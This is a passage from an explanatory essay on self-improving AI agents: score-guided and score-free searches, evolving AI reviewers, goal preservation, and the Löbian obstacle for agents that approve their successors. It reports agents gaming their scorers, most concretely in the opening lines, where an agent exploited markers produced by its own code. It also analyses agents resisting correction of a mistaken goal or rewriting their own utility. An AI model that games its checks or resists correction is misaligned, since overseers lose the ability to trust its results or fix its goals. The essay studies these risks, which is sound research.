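The archive made it possible to go back to the agent with the partial fix, but only after someone had read the code and noticed what the top scorer had done. The scoring program was hidden from the agents while they modified themselves, and Zhang and colleagues found that this sort of cheating was more common when it wasn't hidden. Hiding it wasn't enough, because the program relied on markers that the agents' own code produced. A separate program that recorded every tool call, and that the agents couldn't edit, would have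 been harder to defeat.

In the main SWE-bench experiment, the model that proposed improvements could see the hidden tests for failed tasks, so it could have suggested hard-coding the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and the changes by hand and found no sign that it had. In both experiments, they relied on people reading code as well as on the scores.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

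Even an accurate score may not show which agent to build on. An agent may solve many tasks but have code that is hard to improve, while a weaker one has descendants that keep getting better. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology that here means the agent and all its descendants.

They define an agent's clade metaproductivity, or CMP, as the score that the best member of its clade can be expected to have when the search ends:

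CMP(a) = E[highest score in the clade of a at the end]

Nobody knows this number during the search, so the system estimates it from all the tests that members of the clade have taken so far:

estimated CMP(a) = tasks solved by the clade ÷ tasks attempted by the clade

Suppose agents A and B each have two children, and every agent has attempted ten tasks:

| | Own result | Children's results | Own score | Estimated CMP |
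|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10, 1 of 10 | 60% | 9/30 = 30% |
| B | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10, 8 of 10 | 40% | 19/30 = 63% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine would be more likely to choose A as a parent, because A has the higher score and both have the same number of children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would be more likely to choose B. It works as follows:

1. The program decides whether to create a new agent or test an existing one. After N tests, it creates one if N^α is at least the number of agents it already has. With α = 0.6, for example, 100 tests allow a new agent only if there are 15 or fewer.
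2. To create an agent, it randomly draws a plausible success rate for every existing agent, given the results of that agent's clade. The agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. Clades with few results have a wide range of plausible rates, so the program still tries them occasionally.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code, and the child joins the archive.
4. To test an agent, the program makes similar draws from each agent's own results. The agent with the highest draw attempts one more task.
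5. When the budget runs out, the program returns the agent with the best results of its own, allowing for how many tasks it has attempted.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine saves effort by testing agents one task at a time, so it can move on to another agent after early failures. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives each new agent a full batch of tasks, even if the agent fails the first nine.

Wang and colleagues measured how well different guides predicted an agent's long-term productivity on two benchmarks, Polyglot and SWE-bench Verified (the version of SWE-bench that the Darwin Gödel Machine also used). The guides used by the Darwin Gödel Machine and by SICA, another self-improving coding agent, had correlations with productivity of between 0.27 and 0.44. A guide with a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. The clade estimate had correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified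 and 0.63 on Polyglot. The comparison favours the clade estimate, because it uses results from descendants, whose success it is supposed to predict.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with access to every agent's true CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that each change uses one unit of the budget, and that proofs use none. These assumptions leave out much of what made the original problem hard, because Schmidhuber's machine has only one life and the time it spends on proofs uses up part of it.

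The theorem also assumes access to true CMP values, but the algorithm has only estimates. True CMP depends on the best member of a clade, while the estimate is an average across the clade. If one descendant solves 90 per cent of tasks, nine others solve 10 per cent each, and all take the same number of tests, the average is 18 per cent. The algorithm reduces this problem by testing promising agents more often, which gives them more weight in the average. This does not help with new agents. They have no descendants, so the search must at first rely on their own results, which are a poor predictor.

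On SWE-bench Verified, the best agent from the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 56.7 per cent of the tasks, compared with 53.3 and 50 per cent for the best agents from the other two systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also used less than half as much processor time. SICA ran into repeated errors after using 45 per cent of its budget, so its result is hard to compare. With GPT-5 as its language model, an agent that the Huxley-Gödel Machine evolved matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite.

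### Improving the way of improving

A coding agent that gets better at its test tasks may also get better at editing itself, but this seems unlikely for tasks other than coding. An agent that learns to write better poems, for example, has no obvious advantage in rewriting its own software. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat this as the main limitation of the Darwin Gödel Machine, together with the fixed instructions that tell its agents what to improve.

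A hyperagent combines two parts in one program. The task agent solves problems, and the meta agent makes changes. Because the meta agent can edit the whole program, it can also change how it makes changes. The system works much like the Darwin Gödel Machine:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive, favouring hyperagents with high scores and few working children.
2. The parent's meta agent receives the code, the earlier test results and the number of rounds left. It can change any part of the hyperagent, including itself.
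3. The new hyperagent attempts the test tasks and enters the archive with its score.

In the main experiments, the hyperagents couldn't change the rule for picking parents or the way the researchers tested them. The language model was fixed as well.

On Polyglot, the hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, although they hadn't been tailored to programming. They also improved substantially at predicting whether a scientific paper would be accepted and at writing reward functions for robots, including on test tasks that the search hadn't used. On both, they did better than earlier self-improving systems that hadn't been specially adapted to these tasks. Versions of the hyperagents without self-improvement or without an archive made little or no progress.

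The researchers also tested whether the hyperagents had become better at improving, rather than just better at their tasks. They had hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics develop agents for a new task, which was to grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The hyperagents remained effective, and nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, not the task agent. Among other things, the meta agents had acquired a lasting memory and a way to track performance. This result is stronger evidence of better self-improvement than the Darwin Gödel Machine's rising scores, because a single task score can't separate skill at improving from skill at the task.

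However, the search itself didn't use such a test. It picked parents by their task scores and how many working children they had. Suppose a change makes the meta agent twice as good at finding improvements but leaves the task agent as it was. The hyperagent's score stays the same, so it is no more likely to become a parent. The change helps only if the hyperagent happens to be picked anyway and its descendants then score well. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would credit the hyperagent for those descendants, so combining the two methods could be useful.

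Zhang and colleagues used fixed collections of tasks and fixed evaluation methods in their experiments, and they write that the results don't yet establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

### Choosing changes without scores

All these tests take time and money, and a search that uses the same tasks again and again may produce agents that are good at little else. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, therefore removed task scores from the search. Their system, ELITE, has a language model read the code instead:

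1. The model reads the current agent's code and a short history of earlier changes, and proposes seven improvements. Each addresses a specific weakness in the code.
2. The system makes each change separately, which produces seven children of the same parent.
3. Ordinary scripts check whether each child compiles, loads its tools and has changed only permitted files. Children that fail drop out.
4. The model inspects the remaining children and decides which of their changes complement each other, overlap, conflict or are incomplete. It then writes a new agent that combines the compatible ones.
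5. Further scripts check whether the new agent can call tools and run from start to finish. If so, it replaces the parent. If not, the parent stays.

In one case, a child agent reported whether a command had failed, but timed out when the command produced a lot of output. Another child could read long outputs but didn't report failures. The combined agent did both, and in a small test it returned all 100,000 lines of output with the correct error code. A search that chose between the two children would have lost one of the improvements, at least temporarily.

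In ELITE, a new agent replaces its parent if it passes checks that it works, with no direct test of whether it is better. Any expectation of improvement comes from the language model, which proposed the changes and chose among them.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley systems on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer programming tasks. All three started from the same agent and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model, and each ran three times. The researchers then tested the final agents on 50 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, which none of the searches had used.

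| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Tests during search | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | $8 |

On SWE-bench Pro, ELITE trailed one of the other systems by less than one task out of 60 on average, and the other by less than two. It was faster, taking 4.9 hours compared with 43.2 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 15.7 for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, though the systems ran different numbers of processes in parallel. In these results, the Huxley-Gödel Machine had only a small lead over its predecessor, the Darwin Gödel Machine. With another language model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, and one run per system, the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, the Huxley-Gödel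 Machine 48.3 and ELITE 45.6. ELITE was further behind than with the first model, but it again had the highest scores on the other two benchmarks.

The language model's judgement was useful only when scripted validity checks removed the changes that broke something. Without these checks, ten rounds of changes that the model rated as improvements made the agent worse. The final agents solved 59.4 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench Pro, 51.3 per cent from SWE-bench Verified and 45.3 per cent from Polyglot. The initial agent scored higher on all three.

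With the checks in place, its judgement was good but imperfect. After the search had finished, Ren and colleagues tested the seven children from one early round. Six of them solved between 76.7 and 83.3 per cent of the tasks, and the seventh solved 3.3 per cent. The agent combined from all seven solved 81.7 per cent, more than five of them but less than the best.

That round raised the score by 21.7 points, while the other four accepted changes in the same run added only 5 points in total. The initial agent was simple and had obvious faults, such as not reporting when a command had failed. A language model that has seen a lot of software can recognise such faults by reading the code. The effect of a subtler change may depend on how the model behaves during a task, as with the test-running tool, and reading the code is then less informative. Ren and colleagues say that longer runs would be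 needed to see how progress changes once the obvious faults are gone.

They also tried ELITE on mini-swe-agent, an established agent, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the language model. Over six accepted changes, the agent's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 71.7 to 83.3 per cent, and the first change contributed less than two points. This is only one run, but it suggests that the method can do more than repair a deliberately simple agent.

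### Testing after the search

ELITE can search without a benchmark, but Ren and colleagues needed benchmarks to find out whether the search had worked. In the run they examined most closely, two of the five accepted changes lowered the score. ELITE couldn't detect this, and because it keeps only one line of descent, it couldn't have reverted to a better ancestor. Someone using it for work without a benchmark wouldn't know whether the final agent was the best one, or even better than the first.

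Final scores are easier to trust when the search has not used the test tasks. The Darwin and Huxley systems chose their agents using the same 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks that Ren and colleagues later used to compare them. Their agents improved by more than 26 points on those tasks and hardly changed on the other two benchmarks, so many of the changes may have suited only SWE-bench Pro. But ELITE's agents also improved far more on SWE-bench Pro than on the other benchmarks, even though ELITE's search did not use those tasks. Part of the large gain on SWE-bench Pro must therefore have another cause. Perhaps the initial agent's faults mattered more on longer tasks.

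A variant of ELITE shows more clearly what scores add. It tested each of the seven children on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the one with the highest score, instead of combining them. Its final agent solved 91.7 per cent of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, the best result of any version, but only 62.0 per cent of the Polyglot tasks, one task fewer than the initial agent. The researchers ran this variant only once. Still, a search guided by scores seems better for producing an agent for tasks like those in the test, and less clearly so for producing a better programmer in general.

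None of these benchmarks measures whether an agent's code is secure or whether people can still understand it. Zhang and colleagues warn in their Darwin Gödel Machine paper that if a benchmark leaves out such properties, self-improvement could worsen the resulting faults from one generation to the next. ELITE's scripts wouldn't catch these faults either, since an insecure agent can still compile and run. The language model that reads the code might detect some of them, but only if it checks for them and can follow what the code does.

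## What happens when the standard of judgement changes along the way?

A search that always uses the same test may outgrow it, and some tasks, such as writing scientific papers, have no test. An alternative is to let the judge improve along with the designs, but then a rise in scores could mean either that the designs have become better or that the judge has become more lenient. A system that can rewrite its own goals has a similar problem, because it can raise its score by choosing an easier goal.

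### Replacing the judge on a schedule

The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Iacob and colleagues published in June 2026 and later revised, combines hyperagents with the search method of the Huxley-Gödel Machine and adds a rule for replacing evaluators. Each entry in its archive is a workspace that contains a meta agent and code for several roles, such as a writer and a reviewer. In paper writing, one reviewer stays frozen for an epoch and scores the writers' papers, while the meta agents produce changed writers and rival reviewers. The epoch then ends as follows:

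1. The program compares the frozen reviewer with its challengers on the anchor papers, whose correct decisions are known. The best one takes over, and the frozen reviewer stays if there is a tie.
2. If the reviewer has changed, the program erases the scores that depended on the old one. It keeps all the papers and code, and the reviewers' own results on the anchor.
3. The new reviewer judges an old writer's papers only if the search returns to that writer.

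The comparison in step 1 uses a cautious estimate of each reviewer's accuracy that takes into account how many papers it has judged. A reviewer that judged 9 out of 10 papers correctly gets an estimate of about 64 per cent. One that judged 85 out of 100 correctly gets about 78 per cent, so it ranks higher.

Suppose the old reviewer accepted 40 of a writer's 50 papers, and a stricter new one accepts 4 of another 10. A rival writer has no old scores, and the new reviewer accepts 6 of its 10 papers. Without erasure, the first writer would have 44 acceptances out of 60, or 73 per cent, and would rank above the rival's 60 per cent, even though the rival is better by the new reviewer's standard. When Iacob and colleagues ran the system without erasure, outdated scores accumulated, the reviewers stopped changing, and the search kept returning to the same agents.

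The epochs get longer, and the standard can be replaced after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. This schedule limits repeat judgements of old work to twice the total number of evaluations. If the program judged everything again after each evaluation, the number of repeat judgements would grow with the square of that total.

### A better coder, but not because of a better reviewer

Iacob and colleagues tested the system on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks. The coding agent received two scores, one from the benchmark's tests and one from an AI reviewer that read its proposed code. Only the reviewer changed between epochs. The baseline was a similar search without the changing reviewer. In both searches, the coder used GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort.

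On 28 tasks that neither search had used, the Red Queen system's coder passed 23 (82.1 per cent) and the baseline's coder passed 21 (75.0 per cent). GPT-6 Astra in a standard coding agent passed 68.8 per cent. A pass meant passing the benchmark's own tests, so the result doesn't depend on an AI reviewer's opinion. But the lead over the baseline was two tasks, from one run of each system. On the 166 Polyglot exercises, the Red Queen system's coder passed 71.7 per cent and the baseline's coder 69.9 per cent, a lead of three tasks.

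It is also doubtful that better reviewing produced the better coder. The reviewer changed 11 times during the run, and the best coder appeared after the third change. Every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80 per cent of the code that failed the benchmark's tests, and Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that such reviewers gave the search almost no guidance. The last reviewer, which came too late to help find the best coder, accepted only 21 per cent of failing code but also rejected most of the code that passed.

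Working on the reviewer may have helped in another way. The coder and reviewer shared much of their code, and 83 per cent of the accepted code changes affected shared parts or both roles. A change that helps a reviewer read a project, for instance, could also help a coder. This benefit would come from giving the agents a second task, and wouldn't require the judge to improve.

### Papers that AI reviewers accept

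Paper writing is a harder test of the idea, because the writers' scores come entirely from the changing reviewer. After the search, each of the selected writers wrote 100 papers from titles and abstracts that the search hadn't used. Four AI reviewers then judged them:

| Reviewer | Baseline's writer | Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana reviewer, with fixed instructions | 1% | 5% |
| Published hyperagents reviewer | 12% | 40% |
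| Baseline's evolved reviewer | 64% | 86% |
| Red Queen reviewer | 10% | 31% |
| Average acceptance | 21.8% | 40.5% |

The Red Queen writer in the table took about five times as much computation to find as the baseline's writer. Extra computation explains little of the gain, because another writer from the same Red Queen run averaged 38.8 per cent and took nearly the same computation to find as the baseline's. The gain also doesn't depend on the reviewer that came from the same run as the winning writer. Without that reviewer, the baseline's writer averages 25.7 per cent and the Red Queen writer averages 43.7 per cent.

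No person judged these papers, so the results show that the writer became better at producing papers that several different AI reviewers accept, but not that the papers contain better science. The four reviewers' acceptance rates for the same writer's work ranged from 5 to 86 per cent, so the average of 40.5 per cent depends heavily on which reviewers were on the panel.

A separate experiment with a weaker language model shows why a rising acceptance rate can mislead. When Iacob and colleagues kept the same reviewer throughout, it accepted all 75 of the writer's papers in the final check, while the full system's final reviewer accepted about 90 per cent. But the fixed reviewer judged only 78 per cent of the anchor papers correctly, compared with 95 per cent for the full system's reviewer, although the 95 per cent figure is uncertain by about 10 points.

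### Only a best writer for each epoch

Iacob and colleagues can identify the best reviewer across the whole search but not the best writer, because the anchor contains no decisions on newly written papers. The same applies to their agents that write mathematical proofs.

Suppose the best writer of the first epoch gets 80 per cent of its papers accepted, and the best writer of the third gets 60 per cent. The later writer may be worse, or its reviewer may be stricter. The third epoch's reviewer could judge both writers, but the first epoch's reviewer might disagree with the result. Each verdict is valid by one reviewer's standard, and the search has no rule for choosing which standard to use when comparing writers across epochs.

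The panel of four reviewers provided a common standard, but Iacob and colleagues had to choose it separately from the search. Their results on proofs show how much such a choice can matter. Three AI graders gave the Red Queen system's best proof writer an average of 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by people. But the human-designed system got full marks more often, in 55.0 per cent of the gradings compared with 48.3 per cent, so someone who wants complete proofs would choose a different system from someone who gives credit for nearly complete ones. One of the graders had evolved alongside the Red Queen proof writer. Without that grader's scores, the human-designed system had the slightly higher average, 4.08 compared with 4.03.

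### How small losses can add up

Evaluators do have a common standard, but the program only has estimates of how well they meet it. Iacob and colleagues prove a limit on how much a replacement can lose:

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

Here Q is an evaluator's true score on the anchor, and η is the largest error in any candidate's estimated score. The factor of two comes from the fact that two estimates can err in opposite directions. With η = 0.01, an old evaluator with a true score of 0.800 might be estimated at 0.790, and a challenger with a true score of 0.781 at 0.791. The challenger then replaces the old evaluator, and the true score falls by 0.019.

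The bound applies to one replacement. Over ten replacements with an error of 0.01 each time, it permits a total loss of

10 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.20

so an evaluator that is right 80 per cent of the time could give way, in ten steps, to one that is right 60 per cent of the time. This total is a deduction from the bound, and Iacob and colleagues don't report a loss of this kind.

To lose that much, a search would need bad luck at every step. Each evaluator would have to look 0.01 too good when it takes over and 0.01 too bad at the next comparison. The total loss can exceed 0.02 only because the estimates change as evaluators judge more cases. If the estimates never changed, each new evaluator would need a higher estimate than the one before, and the last could be at most 0.02 worse than the first. In the DeepSWE run, the 11 replacements involved only 8 different reviewers, so some must have lost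 the position and regained it. That couldn't happen if every replacement had been a real improvement by one fixed standard.

One safeguard is to compare each challenger with the first evaluator as well as the current one. If a challenger's estimate must be at least as high as the first evaluator's, its true score can be at most 0.02 below the first evaluator's, no matter how many replacements come between them. The full version of the bound gives this protection automatically as long as the first evaluator stays among the candidates, but the guarantee for a single replacement requires only the current evaluator to be among them.

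Comparing candidates with the first evaluator doesn't protect later gains. If the first evaluator scored 0.60 and the fifth scored 0.90, later evaluators could still gradually fall to 0.58. Keeping the best earlier evaluators in the comparison would prevent this too. The program could also test every candidate on the whole anchor, which removes the estimation error. Every replacement would then raise the anchor score, so with 100 equally weighted cases there could be at most 100 replacements.

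### What an anchor leaves out

Even a perfect score on the anchor is weak evidence of how a judge will perform on cases unlike those in it. The anchor for paper reviewing contained papers by people, but the search needed a judge of papers by AI. The baseline's evolved reviewer had the highest accuracy on new human papers, 88 per cent, and accepted 45 per cent of them. But it accepted between 64 and 86 per cent of the AI writers' papers, a leniency that a comparison on human papers alone wouldn't have revealed.

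Iacob and colleagues added a second source of points to correct this leniency. When a reviewer lost its position, the AI papers it had accepted went into a pool, and later reviewers earned points for rejecting them. The pool made up a quarter of a reviewer's score, and the anchor made up the rest. The resulting reviewer accepted 32 per cent of human papers and about 30 per cent of the Red Queen writers' papers. Its accuracy on human papers was 80 per cent, lower than before.

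Iacob and colleagues call this reviewer calibrated because it treats both kinds of paper alike. But it is too strict by the anchor's standard, since half of the human papers deserved acceptance. The method also counts every paper in the pool as one that should have been rejected, though nobody checked. If some of them were good, the search rewarded reviewers for rejecting good papers. The pool may still have been worth adding, but in that case the researchers were changing the standard, not just measuring reviewers against it more accurately.

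The pool also weakens the bound, because its contents change after each replacement. The possible loss grows by the largest amount that the new pool can change any evaluator's score. Since the pool counts for a quarter of the score, the increase could in principle be 0.25 in a single step, more than the total from ten small estimation errors. The anchor's part of the score stays comparable, so looking at it separately is a better way to tell whether reviewers have improved over several epochs.

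An anchor can also hold evaluators back. If the human reviewers wrongly rejected an original paper, an AI reviewer that recognises its value loses a point. Iacob and colleagues write that a good anchor keeps evaluators accurate but limits them to the judgements it contains, so any progress beyond those must come from something else.

### Would a system change its own goal?

In the Red Queen system, agents can rewrite the reviewers, but they can't edit the anchor or the rule for replacing reviewers. A Gödel machine has more freedom because it can rewrite even its utility function, the formula that defines success. But Schmidhuber requires a proof before any rewrite, and that proof must use the current formula. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) quotes a later paper of his that explicitly applies this rule to changes in the utility function.

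Suppose a Gödel machine's utility is the number of chess games it will win. Before switching to a formula under which every outcome is worth a million, it would have to prove that it will win more games after the switch, not just that it will score higher under the new formula. It probably won't win more games, since the new formula gives it no reason to play well.

Small losses can't add up here as they can with evaluators, because the machine's utility covers the rest of its life. A valid proof must therefore account for any later rewrites the new software would make, whereas the program that replaces reviewers uses only the candidates' current scores. The machine's protection is only as good as its axioms about the world.

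*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues, without relying on proofs, that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. An agent that wants something can expect to get more of it if its future self wants it too. Omohundro calls such tendencies drives because they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists a change that would make it play checkers as well, since it would then play less chess.

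The same page describes some exceptions. A system that has become very poor might accept payment for adding a marketer's products to its goals, and a defeated military system might accept changed goals to avoid destruction. In these cases, the system still judges the change by its present goal. A chess robot facing the scrapyard should agree to play some checkers, because it will play more chess that way than if it refuses.

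### Three ways to evaluate a change of goal

Whether an agent keeps its goal depends on how it predicts and values the future. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) make this precise by distinguishing three kinds of agent. Their example is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. It can type a certain command instead of a move to replace its goal of winning with a formula that always returns the maximum score.

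Suppose the program expects to win 60 of its next 100 games if it leaves its goal alone. After the change it would play carelessly and win 10, but the new formula would give it one point for every game. The three agents calculate as follows:

| Agent | Expected score if it keeps its goal | Expected score if it changes its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | 60 | 10 |

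The hedonistic agent evaluates each future moment by the goal it will have then, so it changes its goal. Afterwards it may care only about surviving and stopping anyone from changing the goal back. The ignorant agent uses its present goal but assumes that it will go on playing as it does now. It is therefore indifferent between changing the goal and keeping it, and may ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent also uses its present goal, but it correctly predicts that it would play badly after the change, so it keeps the goal.

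Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out acting optimally by its original goal, all its later versions will also act optimally by that goal. The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but only in ways that serve the original goal at least as well. They describe part of this result as nearly tautological, because the realistic agent maximises the same goal they use to measure performance.

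The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. It also assumes that the environment doesn't react to modifications, which excludes cases where a marketer pays the agent to change its goal or an enemy spares it for doing so. A realistic agent might accept such an offer because its present goal could favour accepting. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every agent that judges by its present goal will keep that goal. It also doesn't rule out other kinds of cheating by the chess program, such as altering the chessboard software to report wins that never happened.

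Keeping the original goal is desirable only if that goal was right. Suppose the designers had mistakenly rewarded capturing pieces instead of winning. A realistic agent would resist correction because it would predict that a corrected version of itself would capture fewer pieces. Everitt and colleagues also warn that if the designers intend a realistic agent's goal to change as it learns what they want, the agent will want to stop learning and keep its first guess.

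### Do capable systems need a fixed goal?

These arguments concern agents that already have a goal guiding everything they do. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, nostalgebraist asks why we should expect a highly capable AI system to have such a goal. The system would need many skills, such as planning and proving theorems, and a "wrapper" that uses them all for one permanent goal. The preservation argument explains why a system with a wrapper would keep its goal, but not why the wrapper would arise.

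Humans are nostalgebraist's main counterexample. They are far more capable than other apes, yet their goals change over time, and they often permit or even welcome this. Their general skills work for many goals and don't need a permanent one to direct them. So a fixed goal isn't necessary for human-level capability, although the example doesn't show whether much more capable systems would tend to acquire one.

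An answer posted under *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* argues that they would. Its example is Alice, who becomes a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice and werewolf Alice have different goals, so each has reason to restrain the other, or they might agree on a compromise that both then pursue. Either way, the result is more stable. An agent whose goals keep changing wastes effort undoing its own work, and agents that avoid this waste should have more influence.

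The werewolf is a convenient example because Alice knows what she will want at the next full moon and already hates it. People who change their goals usually don't know what they will come to want, and many changes don't undo earlier work. For example, someone who takes up gardening at fifty needn't regret the years she spent learning the violin. The argument seems strong for goals that conflict and alternate, but weaker for goals that develop through experience.

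Another answer is that an agent's old values could favour a new one. Suppose a woman has ordinary moral rules against stealing and killing, and wants to choose a charity. Her rules don't help her choose, so she considers utilitarianism, the principle that she should do whatever produces the most wellbeing. This helps with the charities but might also require her to steal in some situations. She can then restrict the principle to cases her old rules don't cover, modify it until it agrees with them, or reject it. The suggestion is that any system that learns values will tend to do something similar, but it comes with no experiment to support it.

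### By which standard is a new goal better?

When people revise their goals and then approve of the result, their approval is weak evidence that the revision was an improvement, because almost any change looks good when judged by the new goal. A common illustration, which also appears among the answers to nostalgebraist, is to offer Gandhi a pill that would turn him into a murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die. If he had taken it, though, he might have been content with his new goal, just as the hedonistic chess program gives itself the maximum score after adopting a formula that always returns it.

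Judged by the old goal, a change of goal is almost never an improvement unless it happens to serve the old one. By this standard, Gandhi should refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, but much of what people regard as moral progress also counts as a loss. A man who once cared only about his family and comes to care about strangers will give away money his family could have used. By his earlier standard, he has become worse at looking after what matters.

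A change of standard is most clearly an improvement when both the old and the new standard support it. Someone who uses a new principle only where her old rules gave no answer is no worse off by those rules, and can now make choices that she couldn't make before. This test is much like Pareto dominance, and it also leaves many changes unranked. For example, it can't rank the change in someone who once thought slavery acceptable and now condemns it, because the new judgement contradicts the old one.

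Anchoring new values to a list of firm moral judgements doesn't settle such cases either. Under this approach, a new set of values is accepted only if it agrees with the list at least as well as the old set does. But if the list included the judgement that slavery is acceptable, the person who rejected slavery would score worse. The paper reviewer that recognised the value of a wrongly rejected paper had the same problem. People can at least go back and check whether the decision on a paper was a mistake, but to check basic values they would have to use other values, which may also be in dispute.

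People can also judge a change by how it came about. Someone may agree to hear the arguments against her views without knowing where they will lead, and still refuse a pill that would change her views directly. A defender of fixed goals could say that this person always had the same goal, to have well-founded values, and that only her beliefs about which values are well founded have changed. Some proposed AI systems would work this way. They would always aim to do what people want, but their beliefs about what people want would change.

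This reply may be right about some people, but it is too easy to apply to everyone, because after any change one can invent a constant goal that the person was supposedly pursuing. Under Yudkowsky's condition for inferring preferences from behaviour, a supposed goal should improve predictions by more than it complicates the description. "She wants well-founded values" meets this condition only if it rules something out, such as her continuing to hold a view after learning that the evidence for it was forged.

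Even when each change comes about through argument, a person might approve of every small step between the ages of 20 and 60 and end up with values that would have appalled her at 20. Letting her younger self veto the result would rule out most of what she learned in between, but her likely objection is still a useful warning. If she would withdraw it after hearing what she later learned, the change was an improvement by a standard she already had. If she would withdraw it only after her values had changed in some other way, her later approval is no more evidence of improvement than Gandhi's would be after taking the pill.

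## Can a designer judge a successor more capable than itself?

At 20, people can't foresee in detail what they will think at 60, because they don't yet know what they will learn by then. The designer of a more capable successor has a similar difficulty, and has to decide whether to build the successor before finding out what it will do. The designer may be a person, a company or an AI system that rewrites its own code.

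### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains the difficulty with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. To build a program that played better than they did, the programmers had to give up knowing its moves in advance. The idea is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who proposed a story about a human with amplified intelligence. His editor replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

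The programmers did know that Deep Blue would try to win, and they could be more confident about the result of a game than about any of the moves leading to it. Suppose a spectator assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and another program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. On every turn, she has the same expectations about both programs' next move, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A move she thought very unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue plays it, but if Deep Blue plays it, the program has probably found something she missed.

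Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* acknowledges that somebody could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its calculations on paper. But she would then be running the program very slowly, without using her own understanding of chess. The uncertainty does disappear in very simple games such as noughts and crosses, where a careful person already knows the best moves and no program can find better ones.

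The spectator's confidence in Deep Blue depends on knowing what counts as a win. If she watched a strong player play a game whose aim she didn't know, she couldn't say which result to expect or tell whether an odd move was brilliant or careless.

The designer may still be able to recognise skill. In an example from Arbital, people find a huge alien machine with superconducting cables that carry power efficiently between its parts. They could infer that its builders were highly intelligent without knowing what the machine was for, but they couldn't infer whether it was safe to switch on. A search without a fixed target can leave its designer in much the same position. She may see clear signs that the later designs are more competent but have no defined result to expect from them.

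### Approving a successor by proof

An AI system that builds its own successor must approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, think or do. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, point out that the obvious way to plan ignores this limit, because it requires the parent to work out what the successor would do in each situation and evaluate the results. If the parent could do that, the successor wouldn't be any smarter than the parent. Soares and Fallenstein use the term Vingean reflection for reasoning about a smarter agent without predicting everything it does.

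Fallenstein and Soares say in a 2015 paper, summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015), that expected utility theory, the standard model of rational choice, does not account for this kind of reasoning. They therefore review work on agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors. They think real agents are unlikely to base all their behaviour on proofs, but consider proof-based agents the best formal model available.

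Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied such agents in 2013. In a simple version of the model, a parent has a goal G and a proof system T, which consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. The parent takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action will achieve G. Building a successor is an action too, and since the parent can't list everything the successor might do, it needs to prove a general statement:

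for every action b, if the successor does b, then b achieves G

Suppose the successor follows the same rule and uses the same proof system. The parent might then reason as follows:

1. If the successor does b, it has proved in T that b achieves G.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore b achieves G.

The parent has to prove step 2 in T, but it cannot, even though it already relies on T for everything it does. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, T proves φ whenever it proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true". If T could prove step 2 for every statement φ, it would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

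Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true" but doesn't prove φ. Then adding "not φ" to T as an axiom gives a consistent system. This enlarged system can prove that T doesn't prove φ, because otherwise φ would be true. It can also prove that if T doesn't prove φ, then T with "not φ" added is consistent. It therefore proves its own consistency, which Gödel's result rules out for a consistent system, so T must prove φ.

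This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. It arises even if the successor is an exact copy of the parent, so greater intelligence doesn't cause it. Intelligence matters because the parent can't avoid the obstacle by checking each of a smarter successor's actions in advance. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine seems to face the same obstacle whenever the value of a rewrite depends on proofs that the new software will find later.

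### Ways round the obstacle

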